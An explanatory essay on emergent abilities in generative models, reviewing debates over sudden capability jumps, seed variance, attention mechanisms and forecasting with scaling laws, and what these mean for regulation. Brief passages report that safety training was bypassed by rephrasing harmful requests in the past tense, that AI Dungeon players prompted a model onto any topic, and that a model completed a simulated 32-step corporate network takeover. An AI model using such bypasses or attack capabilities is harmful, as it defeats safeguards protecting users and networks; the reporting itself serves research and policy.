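# Emergent properties of generative models and the difficulty of regulating unpredictable behaviour

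## What are emergent properties, and why do they trouble people who write rules?

Generative models, such as those behind the chatbots ChatGPT and Claude, are computer programs that produce new text, images, sound or code after training on very large collections of examples. Emergent properties are abilities and habits that no developer wrote into the model. Developers often discover them only after training ends or after the public starts using the product. These properties matter to law because legislators often regulate products by deciding beforehand what could go wrong and requiring precautions. Lawyers, economists and computer scientists disagree about whether that method can work for a product whose makers learn what it can do by trying it out.

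### How training works

Developers first collect text from across the internet, clean it and split it into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The model is a neural network, made up of layers of simple arithmetic units joined by connections. Each connection has an adjustable strength called a weight. Large models have billions or trillions of these adjustable numbers, or parameters, which have random values before training.

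In the first and longest stage, pre-training, the model receives the beginning of a passage and assigns a probability to every token that could come next. The training software then compares this prediction with the token that actually follows. The error is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to that token. A probability of 0.5 gives an error of 0.69, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a probability of 1 gives 0. The average of these errors is the training loss. An algorithm shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss, and the process repeats on more text. This continues for weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the science to which more than 100 experts contributed.

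The resulting base model continues text well but makes a poor assistant. Developers therefore fine-tune it by training it further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. People also rate the model's outputs, and further training makes the model more likely to produce the kinds they prefer. For mathematics and code, where a computer can check the answer, developers often reward correctness instead.

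Nobody gives the network a list of abilities to learn or writes a routine for addition or for translating French. But the training text includes sums, and a network that can add will predict the token after an equals sign better than one that cannot, so lowering the loss may eventually produce a network that can add. Because the loss is an average over every kind of text, nobody can tell from it whether the network has learned to add yet.

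Developers of older machine-learning products choose a specific task first. A bank that wants to predict defaults, for example, gathers records of past loans and trains a model that outputs only a default score. *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* (2025), a comparison written for policymakers, concludes that the training, outputs and supply chain of generative AI do not fit the assumptions behind existing regulation.

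### Three meanings of "emergent"

Much of the confusion in this debate comes from a single word doing three jobs.

Most technical papers use the definition that Jason Wei and colleagues gave in 2022, in which an emergent ability is one that smaller models lack and larger models have, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller models' results. Wei's catalogue contains 137 such abilities, according to Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci's (2025) survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*. The usual example is three-digit addition in GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in several sizes in 2020. According to Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell (2025), in *Large Language Models and Emergence*, the version with 6 billion parameters got 1% of the sums right, the one with 13 billion got 8%, and the one with 175 billion got 80%. Researchers dispute how much of such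 a jump comes from how the test is scored.

Other writers call a behaviour emergent if it arises from training or use without anyone intending it, whatever the size of the model. Bengio and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm and empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors nobody had trained for, such as endorsing conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice. Their scores on standard tests stayed about the same, so a developer who looked only at the scores would have missed the errors.

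Other effects arise only when models interact with users, institutions or other models, so inspecting a single model could not reveal them. Kolt, Shur-Ofry and Cohen (2025), in *Lessons from complexity theory for AI governance*, give the example of algorithms that predict house prices. Buyers and sellers act on the predictions, prices move, and the new prices become the data for the next predictions. Generative models can form a similar loop, since their output ends up on the web, where developers collect text to train later models.

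The three share an older idea from the study of complex systems. In *The Architecture of Complexity*, Simon (1962) declined to define a complex system formally but described it roughly as a large number of parts that interact in a nonsimple way. Simon wrote that even for somebody who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction, "it is not a trivial matter ..." Simon meant that this is difficult in practice, and expressly denied that the whole exceeds its parts in any metaphysical sense.

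Discussions of AI often drop that qualification. Kim (2024), in *What Is Emerging in Artificial Intelligence Systems?*, a note on law and technology, objects that people use "emergence" to suggest that the machine has developed a mind of its own. Kim argues that a neural network is emergent only in the weak sense, because its behaviour follows entirely from arithmetic on its weights, and the same input under exactly the same conditions gives the same output. People fail to predict the result because there are too many steps to follow, the network's response is nonlinear, and users supply inputs that the developers never tried. Kim therefore argues that lawyers should focus on the human decisions behind a system, which are increasingly spread among many people and distant from the final effect.

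Krakauer and colleagues want to restrict the word "emergent" further. In physics, they point out, a property counts as emergent when it permits a simpler description that leaves the parts out, as fluid dynamics describes water without tracking molecules. Suddenness is irrelevant, and very little of what the AI literature calls emergent meets this standard. They are probably right about the science, but a regulator's problem depends on whether anyone could have predicted the property.

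### Predictable loss, unpredictable abilities

Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues at Anthropic, a company that builds such models, made an early attempt to connect the technical observation to its consequences for policy in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (2022). As developers add parameters, data and computation in the right proportions, a model's loss falls along a smooth curve. The formulas that describe this curve, known as scaling laws, hold over several orders of magnitude. But performance on a particular task may stay flat for a long stretch and then rise sharply. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather, where seasonal averages are far easier to predict than any given day. Each task is a tiny part of what the model does, so performance on it can change quickly while the average changes slowly.

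They add that a model can surprise people even at a fixed size, because its inputs and outputs are open-ended. The makers of *AI Dungeon*, a video game, fine-tuned GPT-3 for fantasy role-playing. Players found that with the right prompts they could get it to discuss any topic, so the game gave them access to nearly everything the underlying model could do.

Ganguli and colleagues also tested a use that they think nobody should adopt. They gave language models of increasing size short descriptions of defendants from Broward County, Florida, and asked whether each would reoffend. The largest model, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, against 66% for COMPAS, an algorithm designed for this purpose. When the description mentioned race, the model's rate of false alarms was 2.21 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones; the ratio for COMPAS was 1.92. The comparison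 comes with heavy caveats because the data contain known errors and biases. The result was also a different kind of surprise from the jump in addition. Accuracy rose with size, and beyond about 12 billion parameters the racial disparity rose smoothly too, but the ability had gone unnoticed because no one had thought to test for it.

A firm can calculate what a given reduction in loss will cost, and lower loss tends to bring better performance across many tasks, so a large training run looks like a sound investment. But the firm cannot say exactly which abilities the model will have. It therefore has good reasons to build and release a model before it knows everything the model can do. Ganguli and colleagues wrote that standards for responsible release were badly needed and missing. The first remedy they proposed was computing infrastructure for universities and governments, so that people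 outside the companies could study large models as well.

### What the drafter of a rule has to know

An ex ante rule sets a requirement that a firm must meet before it sells or uses a product. An ex post rule, such as liability for damages, applies after harm or an incident has occurred. Most industries are subject to both.

Anyone drafting an ex ante rule needs to know what the product is for, what can go wrong with it, and which safeguard would prevent that. Lifts are an easy case. They carry people between floors, the cable may fail, and a brake that grips the guide rails will stop the fall.

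General-purpose models, which can do many tasks and go into many products, make rules harder to write. Developers designed most older algorithms for a specific context, and Brookings' *Effective AI regulation requires understanding general purpose AI* points out that adverse effects are easier to foresee when the context is fixed in advance. Bengio and colleagues report that developers cannot always predict which behaviours will appear when they train a new model. Safeguards are also unreliable. Researchers have got round safety training by putting a harmful request into the past tense, and engineers cannot yet give the quantified assurances that regulators expect in mature safety-critical industries.

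The European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, defines systemic risk by reference to "actual or reasonably foreseeable negative effects" on health, safety, fundamental rights and society. Kolt and colleagues object that this largely leaves out risks that are unpredictable and that cascade from one system to another. The objection has force, but the word "actual" limits it, because the definition covers even an unforeseeable harm once it has happened. It still leaves out harms that have not happened and are not reasonably foreseeable.

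### Risk and uncertainty

Economists describe this gap with the terms "risk" and "uncertainty". In *Risk, Uncertainty, and Profit*, Knight (1921) used "risk" for situations in which people know how outcomes are distributed across a group of similar cases, either by calculation, as with dice, or from past statistics, as with insurance. He used "uncertainty" for situations in which people don't know the distribution, usually because the situation is too unusual for them to assemble a group of similar cases.

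Sunstein (2024), in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context*, separates two conditions that are often both called Knightian uncertainty. Regulators may be able to list the possible outcomes but not assign probabilities to them, or they may be unable even to make the list, which Sunstein calls ignorance. In the case of AI, officials can name the possibility that a chatbot might help a novice make a biological weapon, though they struggle to say how likely it is. They are in ignorance about a habit that nobody has yet imagined. Sunstein gives interaction between the parts of a system as one reason for both conditions, which is also Simon's point.

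Officials can sometimes decide without knowing the probabilities. In one of Sunstein's examples, a regulation costs $100 million and its benefits lie somewhere between $150 million and $5 billion, so it is worth adopting even at the low end. This method fails when the possible harms range from nothing to catastrophe and the possible gains from nothing to enormous, as some people think is true of advanced AI. As cases accumulate, ignorance can turn into uncertainty, and uncertainty into risk. But waiting for that evidence may leave people exposed, while acting early may entrench measures that do not work. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma.

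*Regulating Artificial Intelligence in a World of Uncertainty* (Howell, 2024), a report for the American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a Washington think tank, uses Knight's distinction to criticise current law. Howell argues that risk management suited older software but depends on knowledge of outcomes that nobody has for generative models, so rules based on it cannot prevent the unexpected harms. Howell prefers rules for specific uses, together with insurance and redress. Kolt and colleagues start from much the same premise but want governments to be able to intervene early, so unpredictability alone evidently does not determine how much regulation there should be.

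### The argument in four claims

The case against rules that depend on foresight comes down to four claims.

1. Emergent properties resist prediction. Neither developers nor regulators can reliably say in advance what a new model will be able to do, how it will behave, or what will follow when millions of people use it.
2. Rules that rest on stable cause and effect therefore miss real harms. The drafter guards against the failures that come to mind, and the damage arrives from somewhere else.
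3. The same rules block good uses, because they impose precautions designed for a different technology. A commentary from AEI compares them to the red flag laws, nineteenth-century British statutes that required somebody to walk ahead of a self-propelled vehicle on the road.
4. Transparency mandates are an instance. If the law insists that a person be able to follow how a model reaches its output, developers will drop black-box models, which are too complex to follow, in favour of transparent models, whose whole decision rule a person can read. On this view the transparent models are less accurate, and the public is worse off.

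Each of these claims has to be judged separately. The "therefore" in the second needs its own support, because some rules work without a forecast. A duty to report serious incidents, for example, applies whatever the incident turns out to be. Showing that rules block good uses requires evidence that people delayed or abandoned applications because of those rules. The transparency claim depends on readable models predicting worse, which research on emergence cannot establish. It also applies to only some transparency laws. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, for instance, deals with developers' safety frameworks and incident reports and does not require a model that a person can read.

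The claim that emergent abilities are unpredictable still comes first, because the argument that drafters cannot foresee harms is much weaker without it. The best-known evidence for this claim is a set of graphs, like the one for three-digit addition, in which model after model scores near zero before scores rise steeply.

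## Do new abilities really appear suddenly?

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) collects many of these graphs from earlier work. The horizontal axis usually shows training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in FLOP. The vertical axis shows the score on one task.

One graph shows results for adding and subtracting three-digit numbers and multiplying two-digit ones. GPT-3 models scored above zero only at about 2 × 10^22 FLOP, with 13 billion parameters. LaMDA, a family of models from Google, did so only at 10^23 FLOP, with 68 billion parameters. Results were similar on MMLU, a multiple-choice test that covers 57 subjects including law, history and mathematics. Models with up to about 10^22 FLOP did no better than guessing, and models with 3 to 5 × 10^23 FLOP did much better.

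Experts can misjudge why a model's scores don't improve with size. GPT-3 failed at every size on a test that asks whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Its developers thought the network's design might be the reason and suggested trying another. Google later trained PaLM, which had much the same design but used about eight times the compute, and it scored above chance.

The model size at which an ability appears can also differ between model families. A version of PaLM with 62 billion parameters did better than random guessing on 14 tasks where GPT-3 (175 billion) and LaMDA (137 billion) had not. Wei and colleagues suggest better training data as one possible reason.

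Some of the steepness comes from gaps in size between the models. The leap in three-digit addition came between GPT-3's two largest versions, one about thirteen times the size of the other. There was no model in between, so the two points on the graph are joined by a steep line that cannot show how the ability grew between them. The smaller version could already solve two-digit sums about half the time, according to the paper that introduced GPT-3, *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020).

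### How scoring can create a jump

Wei and colleagues saw another weakness in their evidence, because a test that accepts only an exactly correct answer can hide gradual improvement. On six of their emergent tasks, the loss fell as small models got larger, even though the models' scores did not improve.

*Scaling Laws for Autoregressive Generative Modeling* (2020) had already reported hints of this in a test that asked GPT-3 models of increasing size to name the first and second presidents of the United States. Tiny models gave the right names almost no probability. Larger ones favoured George Washington for both questions, and only the largest distinguished between the two. But the loss on the correct answer fell smoothly as model size increased.

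In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo expressed this suspicion as a calculation. If an answer is L tokens long and the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole answer is right with probability p^L. For a ten-token answer, this gives the following probabilities.

| Chance of getting each token right (p) | Average number of right tokens out of 10 | Chance of getting all 10 right (p^10) |
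|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.8 | 8 | 10.7% |
| 0.9 | 9 | 34.9% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90.4% |

The model's exam score rises by less than 11 points between the first and second rows, while it gains three correct tokens per answer. The score then rises by almost 80 points between the second row and the last, although the model gains fewer than two more correct tokens per answer.

If a model gives each correct token probability p, its loss per token is −ln p, and its chance of getting all L tokens of an answer right is p^L, or e^(−L × loss). If the loss falls smoothly as models grow, as scaling laws describe, this chance stays near zero for a long time and then rises steeply, more so for longer answers, even without any abrupt change inside the model.

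Schaeffer and colleagues tested GPT-3 models on two tasks, multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. They kept the models' answers and changed only the scoring. Exact-match accuracy jumped as the models got larger, but performance improved smoothly with size when they instead counted how many tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to reach the right answer.

They also wrote more test questions. A model that gets one answer in a thousand right will usually score zero on a test of a hundred questions. On the longer test, every model scored above chance, including the small ones that had seemed unable to do the task.

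Multiple-choice tests can create a jump in a different way. The usual score is 1 if the model gives the correct option the highest probability and 0 otherwise. If that probability rises from 0.30 to 0.40 while the best wrong option stays at 0.35, the score changes from 0 to 1. On tasks where LaMDA had shown a jump, Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score, which measures the squared difference between the model's probabilities and the correct answer, and the jump disappeared.

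Researchers have even produced apparent emergence deliberately, by changing how they measured performance. They trained small networks to compress and rebuild photographs, a task on which the average error falls smoothly as the network grows. When they instead counted the images whose error fell below a chosen cut-off, the networks seemed to acquire the ability suddenly.

The most quoted figure from this work is that exact match and the multiple-choice grade account for over 92% of the emergent abilities claimed on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks. The artefact could be present in those cases, but confirming it in any one of them requires rescoring the answers, and Schaeffer and colleagues could do that only for models whose outputs they could get.

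Publicity for the paper made a stronger claim than the paper itself. An article from Stanford's AI institute, HAI, quoted Schaeffer as saying that the mirage "only exists because of the programmers' choice of metric". In the paper, Schaeffer and colleagues explicitly allow that language models could have emergent abilities, and conclude only that some of the reported ones appear to be mirages.

### When only a complete answer counts

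A smoother score is better for forecasting, but it may not measure what people care about. For example, an invoice with nine out of ten digits correct would score well on per-digit accuracy but be useless to a customer.

In a current example from computer security, the United Kingdom's AI Security Institute (AISI) built a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, from initial reconnaissance to full takeover, that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours. In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish it, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts and averaging 22 steps across all 10. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16 steps, according to the news site The Decoder.

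The ability seemed to appear from nothing when only completed attacks were counted, but the step count showed a gain of six over the previous model. Defenders of real networks have reason to care about both measures, because completed attacks reflect the damage and step counts could have given some warning of it. The next change came without a new product, when a later version of the same model finished 6 out of 10 attempts in AISI's tests.

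In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) solved the p^L calculation for L to find how long a task a model can complete. If a model gets each step right with probability p, it has an even chance of finishing ln(0.5)/ln(p) steps without a mistake. That is about 69 steps at p = 0.99 and about 693 at p = 0.999, so a gain of less than one percentage point per step makes the feasible task about ten times as long.

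Their experiments also show that the formula has limits. They gave models a list of words, each paired with a number, then named one word at a time and asked for a running total of the numbers. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best model tested made a mistake within 15 steps in more than half of its attempts, far sooner than a constant accuracy of 99% per step would imply.

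Accuracy per step fell as the task went on, partly because a model that sees its own earlier mistakes becomes more likely to make new ones. Models that reason in writing before answering did not have this problem. Schaeffer and colleagues likewise concede that their assumption of independent tokens is false, but defend it as an approximation that gives the right shape.

### Jumps that survive a change of score

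Wei and colleagues had argued from the start that scoring could not fully explain the sudden improvements. Many of their examples were classification tasks, which have no long answer to get wrong, and partial credit would not explain why the intermediate steps of a calculation also improve abruptly.

Berti and colleagues add that the statistic Schaeffer and colleagues used to search BIG-Bench for emergence can miss obvious cases. It divides the total rise in a score by the median rise between one model and the next. Suppose four models of increasing size score 5%, 10%, 20% and 90%. The total rise is 85 points and the median rise is 10, so the statistic is 8.5. That is below the threshold for emergence, although most people would call the rise from 20% to 90% a jump.

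More direct evidence comes from *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), which tested models at many stages of training on MMLU and on C-Eval, a comparable test in Chinese. Whether answers were scored by accuracy, the probability of the correct option, or the Brier score, performance improved little until the training loss fell below a certain value, then improved rapidly.

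Using the Brier score removed the jumps in one study but not in another. The studies used different models and tasks, and the second plotted performance against training loss instead of model size. Neither result overturns the other, so it is sensible to check each claimed ability separately. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), a survey, likewise attributes some reported cases to the choice of metric, but also describes sharp transitions under continuous metrics and in the loss on individual examples. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends checking whether a jump survives changes of metric, test questions and prompt, and whether anyone can find a mechanism behind it.

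### The same recipe, different models

Most of these graphs are limited because each point usually represents one training run, and training involves chance. A number called the random seed fixes the network's starting weights and, in many set-ups, the order of its training data. Two runs with the same code, data and network size but different seeds produce different networks.

In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2026) repeated the same training runs with different random seeds. In one experiment, they trained small networks to add numbers of up to 35 digits, using 200 seeds at each network size, and tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes, the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned to handle longer numbers and one that had largely failed. As the network got bigger, the ability grew steadily with some seeds and appeared in a single jump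 with others.

Exact-match scoring could have produced the clusters, so Zhao and colleagues repeated the analysis with a continuous measure, the highest loss on any token in the answer, and still found the clusters.

Gradual change can produce sudden jumps in scores. Suppose that every run scores either 5% or 95%, and that only the chance of scoring 95% rises with model size.

| Model size | Chance that a run succeeds | Mean score over many runs | Most common score |
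|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest | 10% | 14% | 5% |
| Second | 30% | 32% | 5% |
| Third | 60% | 59% | 95% |
| Largest | 90% | 86% | 95% |

The mean climbs steadily, but a company that trains only one model at each size never sees it. With these numbers, there is a 71% chance that the company's results will show a single jump from 5% to 95%. Chance determines whether the jump comes at the second, third or fourth size. There is also a 25% chance that the ability will appear at one size and vanish at a larger one.

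Size still mattered in the real experiments, where no run succeeded at the addition task below a certain capacity. A cluster of successful runs appeared abruptly once networks had enough layers or attention heads. Zhao and colleagues therefore accept that some abilities have a genuine threshold. This threshold is well below the size at which most runs succeed. On a graph of single runs, however, it would usually appear to be at that larger size.

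The researchers could not afford to train large language models from scratch dozens of times. Instead, they took Qwen2.5-0.5B, an existing model with half a billion parameters, and replaced the weights in its last attention layer and output layer with random numbers. They then trained the whole model further on mixtures of news text and MMLU questions, using 80 different reinitialisations for each mixture.

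When MMLU questions made up 5% of the text, most of the 80 models scored near 0%, below the 25% expected from guessing among four options, because they had not learned to answer in the multiple-choice format. At 10%, the models split into two groups, one still near 0% and the other at 25% or above. Above 20%, all 80 scored around 25% or better. A larger model, with 1.5 billion parameters, consistently scored around 25% or better when the questions made up 10% of the text.

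The split at 10% also appeared in the loss on the MMLU answers, where a statistical test rejected the hypothesis of a single cluster (p < 0.001). The training loss formed one smooth cluster across the 80 seeds, so a developer who watched only that loss would have seen no sign that only some of these models could take the test. The ability was modest, however, because the two groups differed mainly in whether a model could produce a valid answer, and much less in whether it knew law or history.

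In a third experiment, Zhao and colleagues trained small networks to turn statements such as "My unicorn does move" into questions such as "Does my unicorn move?", and the networks developed different habits. The training examples fitted both a rule that moves the first auxiliary verb and a rule that moves the main one, which is the rule English uses. The two rules give different results for a sentence such as "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move".

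With six layers and a training set that favoured the English rule, most of the 80 runs got 100% on such sentences, and some got 0%. A network that follows either rule scores about 100% on sentences like those in training, so both kinds would have passed an ordinary test. This may matter more to a regulator than the arithmetic, because approval of one model is weak evidence about a second model built and trained the same way if the test leaves out the cases where they differ.

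Most of what a model learns is less sensitive to luck. In *PolyPythias*, van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues (2025) trained small language models at five sizes, with ten seeds each, and found that average scores on standard tests hardly varied between seeds. Only 2 of the 50 runs were outliers. Individual answers varied more. Two models that differed only in seed agreed at about 0.5, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement.

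*From Parallels to Divergence* (2026), a study of how models learn grammar, compared three seeds under more than 3,000 combinations of grammatical pattern and training set-up. On a scale from 0 to 1, the median gap between the best and worst seed was 0.02, and in nine cases out of ten it was at most 0.16. Large differences seem to occur mainly in particular skills, especially those the model can only just learn or those for which the data support more than one rule.

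### What changes inside the network

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the event inside a model that causes a sudden jump in ability. They used Pythia, a family of openly available language models, in five sizes from 14 million to 410 million parameters, with ten random seeds for each size. Pythia's developers had saved copies of each model, called checkpoints, throughout training, so the researchers could find the point at which an ability appeared.

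One test was copying. The model receives a string of digits, then the same string again without its last digit, and has to supply that digit. All ten runs learned to do this at the two largest model sizes, but some runs at smaller sizes never did. The point in training at which models learned the task varied widely between seeds, though larger models learned it earlier on average. In the plotted run, the probability of the correct digit stayed very low for most of the time before the model learned the task, then rose sharply between one checkpoint and the next. Probability is a continuous measure, so scoring cannot explain that rise.

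These jumps happen over time within a single training run, whereas Wei and colleagues had plotted jumps across model sizes. The two are connected because training stops at a fixed point. If an ability appears at a random moment, some models of a given size will have it by the end of training and others will not. Larger models reach it sooner, so more of their runs succeed.

The jump comes from a change in attention heads, the parts of the network that control which earlier tokens influence the prediction of the next one. The relevant heads spread their weight roughly evenly over the text before the jump and concentrated it on a few tokens afterwards, a pattern researchers call sparse. For the copying task, the model needs both a head that came to focus on the previous token and another that came to focus on the matching place in the first copy of the string.

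To test whether these patterns caused the ability, Baherwani and colleagues copied them from the checkpoint just after a jump into the checkpoint just before it, leaving the rest of the earlier model unchanged. Copying the patterns of 16 heads recovered most of the missing performance. The gain came from the combination of heads rather than from any single one.

This is good evidence that the missing component was attention, but it does not mean that engineers can produce an ability on demand. The two checkpoints were at most 1,000 steps apart in a run of 143,000, and the researchers chose the 16 heads because they had the largest effect on that same example.

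An artificial task used by Baherwani and colleagues suggests why a network can take so long to find a useful pattern and then learn it so fast. They gave small networks a row of 16 random bits and asked for 16 more, each of which depended on whether the number of ones among three particular input bits was odd or even. Knowing only two of the three bits does not help predict the answer, so a network that has found part of the pattern predicts no better than one that has found none. Training therefore has little signal to guide it until the network has found all three bits.

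The loss stayed flat for long periods and dropped sharply each time the heads learned one of the patterns. When the researchers manually steered attention towards the correct bits, the networks learned the task smoothly and almost immediately. In a second artificial task, longer inputs made the flat periods longer, and at the longest setting the networks made no progress in 10,000 steps unless their attention was steered. More attention heads improved learning on both tasks. The researchers suspect that each head searches for the right pattern separately, so a network with more heads is more likely to find it. This would help explain why larger models acquire abilities sooner.

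Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, argue that the average training loss can fall smoothly even if learning happens in jumps, because the jumps happen at different times for different examples. They trained a small model to add three-digit numbers and grouped the examples whose loss fell at the same moments. The groups matched the position of the digit in the answer. When they also separated the changes in loss by the direction in which the weights were moving, they could identify when the model learned to carry.

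### What a score of zero can mean

Schaeffer and colleagues were right that people had mistaken a property of their tests for a property of the models, and that finer scores and longer tests often reveal steady progress. But some abilities are absent in smaller models and present in larger ones, as Wei and colleagues argued, and extrapolating from flat scores does not predict them. Both groups relied mainly on graphs that could not separate the effect of model size from chance differences between training runs.

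A model may score zero on a task for several reasons. It may be too small to learn the task at all. It may be getting most of each answer right on a test that gives no partial credit, in which case a finer scoring method will show its progress. Or the training run may have been unlucky, and the same method would succeed with another random seed. Rescoring a single model can't test this last explanation. That takes repeated training runs, which give a probability of success but no guarantee about the next model. If an ability becomes steadily more likely as models grow, "unpredictable" is too strong a word for it, whether or not forecasters use that information well.

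The evidence for this account comes from small models. Baherwani and colleagues studied elementary skills in models with fewer than a billion parameters and say they do not know whether the findings extend to larger models and more sophisticated abilities. Zhao and colleagues used toy tasks and models that they had partly erased and retrained. The studies also overlap, because Naomi Saphra co-wrote three of them and the Pythia runs that Baherwani and colleagues examined match the set that van der Wal and colleagues released.

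Repeating a training run dozens of times at the scale of a commercial system would cost more than any developer is likely to spend on the question. The largest comparable set that van der Wal and colleagues list is ten runs of a model with 7 billion parameters, and the model's developers had not released the checkpoints.

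## How well can a model's abilities be forecast before it is built?

A developer who can afford only one very large training run can still afford many small ones, and can use them to predict how the large one will turn out. The easiest thing to predict is the training loss. Over a wide range it follows a scaling law of the form

loss = a·C^(−b) + c

where C is the training compute and a, b and c are positive numbers that researchers choose to fit the small runs. The number c is the loss that would remain however much compute a developer used, because nobody can predict text perfectly. Only the other term shrinks. The table below uses invented values: b is 0.05, c is 1.7, and the shrinking term starts at 1.

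| Training compute, relative to the smallest run | a·C^(−b) | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 2.70 |
| 10 | 0.89 | 2.59 |
| 100 | 0.79 | 2.49 |
| 1,000 | 0.71 | 2.41 |
| 10,000 | 0.63 | 2.33 |

A developer who had trained the three cheapest models could draw a curve through their losses and use it to predict the loss of the most expensive one. But a customer or an official cannot work out from a loss of 2.33 what the model can do. Suppose that one token in 100,000 is the answer to a sum, and that learning to add cuts the loss on those tokens from 4.6 to 0.1. The average loss over all tokens falls by 4.5/100,000, or 0.000045, which is far too little to show in the table, so the forecast of 2.33 would look equally good whether or not the model had learned to add.

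Forecasters therefore need a second step that predicts the model's score on a concrete ("downstream") task, such as arithmetic or coding, from its loss. Most of the difficulty is in that step.

### What OpenAI predicted about GPT-4

OpenAI described the best-known attempt in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023). Shortly after GPT-4's training began, and without using any partial results, the company's engineers accurately predicted the model's final loss on OpenAI code kept out of the training data. They did this by fitting the formula above to models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

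They also predicted how well GPT-4 would write short programs, using HumanEval, a set of Python problems that a computer can mark. For each problem they took the pass rate, which is the share of a model's attempts that succeed. The average logarithm of the pass rate followed another power law:

−(average of log pass rate) = α·C^(−k)

where α and k are again positive numbers fitted to the small runs. Taking the logarithm brings out progress that a simple pass mark would hide. A model that improves from one success in 1,000 attempts to one in 100 still fails nearly every time, but its log pass rate has risen as much as that of a model that goes from 10% to 100%.

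The small models used for this forecast had at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute. The engineers set aside the 15 hardest problems and sorted the rest into six groups by difficulty. They published a graph for the third-easiest group, where GPT-4's result matched the prediction very closely. Their predictions for the other groups were almost as good, except that GPT-4 did worse than expected on the easiest problems.

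Developers can forecast a larger model's abilities by extrapolating from the pass rates of smaller ones, but only on problems that every model in the comparison solves at least once, given enough attempts. This works for an ability that small models show occasionally. If the small models never succeed, there is no pass rate to extrapolate, and a new ability is most likely to come as a surprise in these cases.

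OpenAI also reported a task on which the trend had been misleading. In Hindsight Neglect, a model must judge whether somebody was right to take a bet. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the model first sees worked examples in which every good bet won and every bad bet lost, and then gets a case in which a good bet lost or a bad bet won. For example, a player might accept a 90% chance of losing $100 for a 10% chance of winning $50, and happen to win. The bet loses $85 on average, so the player should have refused it. A model that has learned from the examples to approve any bet that won gives the wrong answer.

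Larger models had tended to do worse on this task than smaller ones, a pattern researchers call inverse scaling. GPT-4 reversed the pattern, so anyone who had extrapolated from the earlier models would have wrongly predicted that it would do worse than they did.

Outsiders could not have made any of these forecasts, because OpenAI kept the model's size, training compute and data secret. The company said it planned to register predictions for various abilities before future large training runs, and hoped other developers would adopt the same goal.

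### Most tasks do not follow a simple curve

HumanEval may have been a favourable case. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) checked whether scores on 46 tasks from another team's study followed a simple curve as the loss fell. They did on only 18 tasks (39%). The researchers sorted the other 28 into five patterns: inverse (scores fall as the loss improves), nonmonotonic (scores change direction), noisy (scores vary too much for a curve to be meaningful), trendless, and breakthrough (scores stay low, then rise sharply).

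Even the text used to measure the loss can change the conclusion. Training losses are not comparable between models trained on different data, so researchers measure the loss of both models on the same separate text, called validation data. Lourie and colleagues compared models trained on two large text collections, C4 and RedPajama, using CoQA, a test in which the model answers a series of questions about a passage. The RedPajama models appeared to improve faster when the loss was measured on C4, but the C4 models appeared to improve faster when it was measured on computer code in 100 programming languages.

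The models and their CoQA scores were the same in both comparisons. The reversal probably happened because RedPajama contains a good deal of code and C4 contains very little. Training on RedPajama lowers a model's loss on code without making it much better at CoQA, so its CoQA score looks poor for a model with such a low loss.

Small differences in method matter too. Two teams tested models on CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test, with set-ups that differed in the number of answer options and in other ways. One team's results followed a clean curve, while the other's changed direction.

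The 39% figure may understate how well careful forecasters could do. On the BoolQ test, one team found no trend only because its models covered too narrow a range of losses. The other team, whose models covered a wider range, did find a trend. Some of the 28 irregular tasks might also look regular with more data. Lourie and colleagues limit their conclusion to current practice.

Multiple-choice scores are also hard to predict because they depend on how a model divides its probability among the wrong answers, according to *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024). Suppose a forecaster correctly predicts that a model will give the right option a probability of 0.3. If the three wrong options share the rest equally, each gets about 0.23 and the model is marked correct. If one of them gets 0.5, the model is marked wrong.

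### Better forecasts over shorter distances

If no single formula fits every task, a forecaster can try learning the curves from examples. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (Hu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) trained a small neural network on the histories of 144 training runs, each with scores on 66 tasks. For a new run, the network receives the scores so far and the probabilities that the model being trained gives to 256,000 separate tokens. Averaging the loss discards most of that information, since two models with the same average may give low probabilities to quite different tokens.

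The network's predictions missed the true scores by 1.99 percentage points on average. Logistic scaling laws, which assume an S-shaped curve between loss and score, missed by 3.56 points, even with the true future loss as an input. The network also worked on families of models that were not in its training data. It gives each forecast a range meant to contain the true score 80% of the time, and the ranges did so 77.6% of the time.

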